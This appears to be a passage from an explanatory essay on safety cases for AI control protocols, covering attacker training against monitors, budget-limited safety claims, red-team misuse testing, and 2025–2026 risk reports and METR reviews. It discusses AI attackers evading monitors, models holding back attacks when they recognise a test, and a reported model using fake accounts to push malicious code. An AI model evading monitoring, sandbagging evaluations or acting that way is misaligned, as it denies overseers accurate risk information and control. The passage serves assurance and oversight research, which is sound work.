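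These errors are fairly easy to prevent. The developer can log how often each protocol runs, compare those frequencies with the tested ones, and generate the random draws that select the protocol somewhere the AI system can't access.

Keeping the claim up to date is harder, because each new version of the AI system is a new attacker and a change in its work brings new tasks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) therefore make continued testing part of the argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer keeps a red team testing the safeguards after release, and strengthens them or restricts access before the estimated risk passes a set threshold.

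#### Is a loss of L acceptable?

Even if all five premises hold, $L$ may be too high. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage. Suppose one decision can cost at most $\rho$, and $k$ decisions pass before retraining corrects the system. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than in proportion to

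$$\rho k \sqrt{T} .$$

The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as $T$ grows, and four times as many decisions halve the bound on it.

A low average loss isn't enough if a single successful attack would be a disaster. To keep the chance of any success below 1 percent over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of success per attempt must be below about one in 100,000. Population training may still be useful for finding attacks, but few developers could do enough runs to show that the remaining risk is that low.

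### What survives when training does not converge

Each way in which training can fail undermines a particular claim and usually leaves a weaker one standing:

| What went wrong | Claim it undermines | Check that could expose it | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks succeed until the budget runs out | No attack causes a loss above $L$ | Train another attacker against the final mixture | The mixture can lose at least $L$, and loses no more than that to the attacks in the population |
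| Worst-case loss rises between rounds | The newest mixture is the safest | Test every saved mixture against every attack, including later ones | The best saved mixture loses at most its measured loss to these attacks |
| Old attacks work again | New defenders keep the old protections | Replay old attacks against each new defender | Each saved defender resists the attacks that failed against that exact version |
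| Strategies change after joining the table | The table describes a single game | Freeze every strategy and measure the payoffs again | The new payoffs hold for the frozen versions |
| The training target hides a weakness | No strategy outside the population helps | Run the oracle against the meta-game's equilibrium | The oracle found no improvement against the target it used |
| The oracle gets stuck | The worst-case loss is close to $L$ | Plant weaknesses, change the search method, train fresh attackers | This search, with this budget, found nothing above $L$ |

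Replaying old attacks, testing saved mixtures and freezing strategies use only material the developer already has, so with enough runs these checks are conclusive to within a known margin of error. Training another attacker, running the oracle again and changing the search method each require a new search, which can fail for the same reason as the original one.

Some of the remaining claims are also more useful than others. If a developer's newest mixture is worse than an earlier one, they can deploy the earlier one without losing anything, as long as they use separate runs to choose it and to score it. A developer whose oracle is stuck has only a record of what one search failed to find. That record can help compare protocols, because a protocol that a weak search defeats is clearly worse than one it doesn't, but it sets no upper limit on harm in deployment.

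### Claims limited by attacker, access and compute

Instead of promising that no attack exists, a developer can specify the attackers that the promise covers. For example:

> An attacker that is built from the deployed model and knows the protocol's rules causes undetected harm on at most 2 percent of routine coding tasks, provided it is limited to 10,000 attack attempts on a copy of the protocol and 1,000 GPU-hours.

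The 2 percent figure can be read as an observation or as a prediction. The observation is that no attacker trained within these limits exceeded 2 percent, which the developer can establish by testing. The prediction is that no attacker within these limits could exceed 2 percent, which also requires that nobody could use the same budget much better than the developer did. Only the prediction is a safety claim, so the developer should not present the observation as one.

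A developer who claims safety against attackers below a compute limit has to specify what those attackers start with. In the Go results, anyone who already had the eighth attacker could train the ninth with only 3.6 percent of the final defender's compute, and the ninth won 59 percent of its games. From the fresh attackers alone, a developer might have estimated that an attacker with 5 percent of the defender's compute would win about one game in twenty at 4,096 visits. That estimate would have been wrong for an attacker who could build on earlier attacks, so the developer should lower the limit if attacks become public.

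Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed example of a limited claim. In it, a developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds little to the risk of large-scale misuse by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests. For each member of the team, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting round the safeguards, then fits a curve and extends it.

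The developer next estimates how long novices would keep trying. Suppose 80 of 100 would-be attackers give up after one month and 20 continue for three. If the safeguards cut the success rate from 1 to 0.1 percent for one-month attempts and from 5 to 1 percent for three-month attempts, the expected number of successes falls from 1.8 to 0.28. The developer can thus use a measurement of effort to estimate risk, which a success rate alone would not allow.

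Bans would leave the red team with less time to look for weaknesses, so in the main test the developer doesn't ban anyone. Instead, it tells members when they would have lost their accounts and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate test of the banning system determines the penalty. A test of a control protocol could likewise record when the monitor catches an attacker but let the attacker continue.

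The argument requires the red team's members to be more competent on average than individual novices, with comparable resources and good incentives. A company can meet this condition by hiring experts. It is much harder to find a tester who is clearly better than an AI attacker, especially once AI systems outperform experts at the task. An AI system also may not lose interest after a month, so limits on its access and number of attempts are a better basis for the claim than limits on its patience.

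Clymer and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the next month. The developer forecasts risk one month ahead because the example assumes that a fix takes up to a month. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer would really need. If attackers improve as suddenly as the original ring attacker did in Go, extrapolating smoothly from past results could badly underestimate the next month's risk. A safety margin allows for some of this error, but nobody knows how large it should be.

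A limited claim is most useful when the developer can enforce the limits, for instance by keeping copies of the monitor away from the AI system, and when the tester has a much larger budget than the attacker. Limited claims also allow a fair comparison of two protocols if both face the same search. They are least useful when the attacker may be more capable than every tester and one successful attack would cause irreversible harm.

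### Assurance practice in 2025 and 2026

Published safety cases for AI are mostly sketches and templates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) starts its review of them with nine papers, whose arguments range from a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks to training by debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes several types of safety case. An inability case is an argument that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. A control case relies on supervision, and an incentives case relies on the training process, as the debate sketch does. Attack tests matter most to a control case, because it has to hold even if the system is trying to cause harm.

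Companies have begun to publish less formal risk reports, and outside reviewers have begun to check them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but warned that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning.

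The sensitivity of the tests came up again in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. A poorly supported conclusion can still be true, so a reviewer has to judge the conclusion and the evidence separately.

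The effect of test awareness is hard to measure from the results alone. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Training an attacker model to cause harm partly meets this need, but the model might still hold back its best attacks if it recognises the test.

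Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models could have stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness than the company believes. As with the five premises above, numbering the claims lets a critic challenge them one at a time.

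Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

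The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these criticisms. If a method would report low risk whether the true risk was low or high, its result gives no information about the true risk, like a search with $s = 0$ in the earlier formula. The same objection applies when a population stops finding attacks and nobody has shown that it could find any that remain.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

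Better access would help reviewers, but they also need testable claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A claim limited to a stated type of attacker, level of access and amount of compute would be easier to falsify, because an outsider could train an attacker within those limits and see whether it does more harm than the developer said.

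METR (June 2026) judged periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. Periodic assessment suits a control protocol because developers may use a model internally before releasing it, and every change to the model or the work it does can make an earlier attack search out of date.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and not because of its safeguards or alignment training. This is close to an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warned in 2025 that such arguments might soon stop applying. If a more capable model got the same test results, METR would have less reason to agree.
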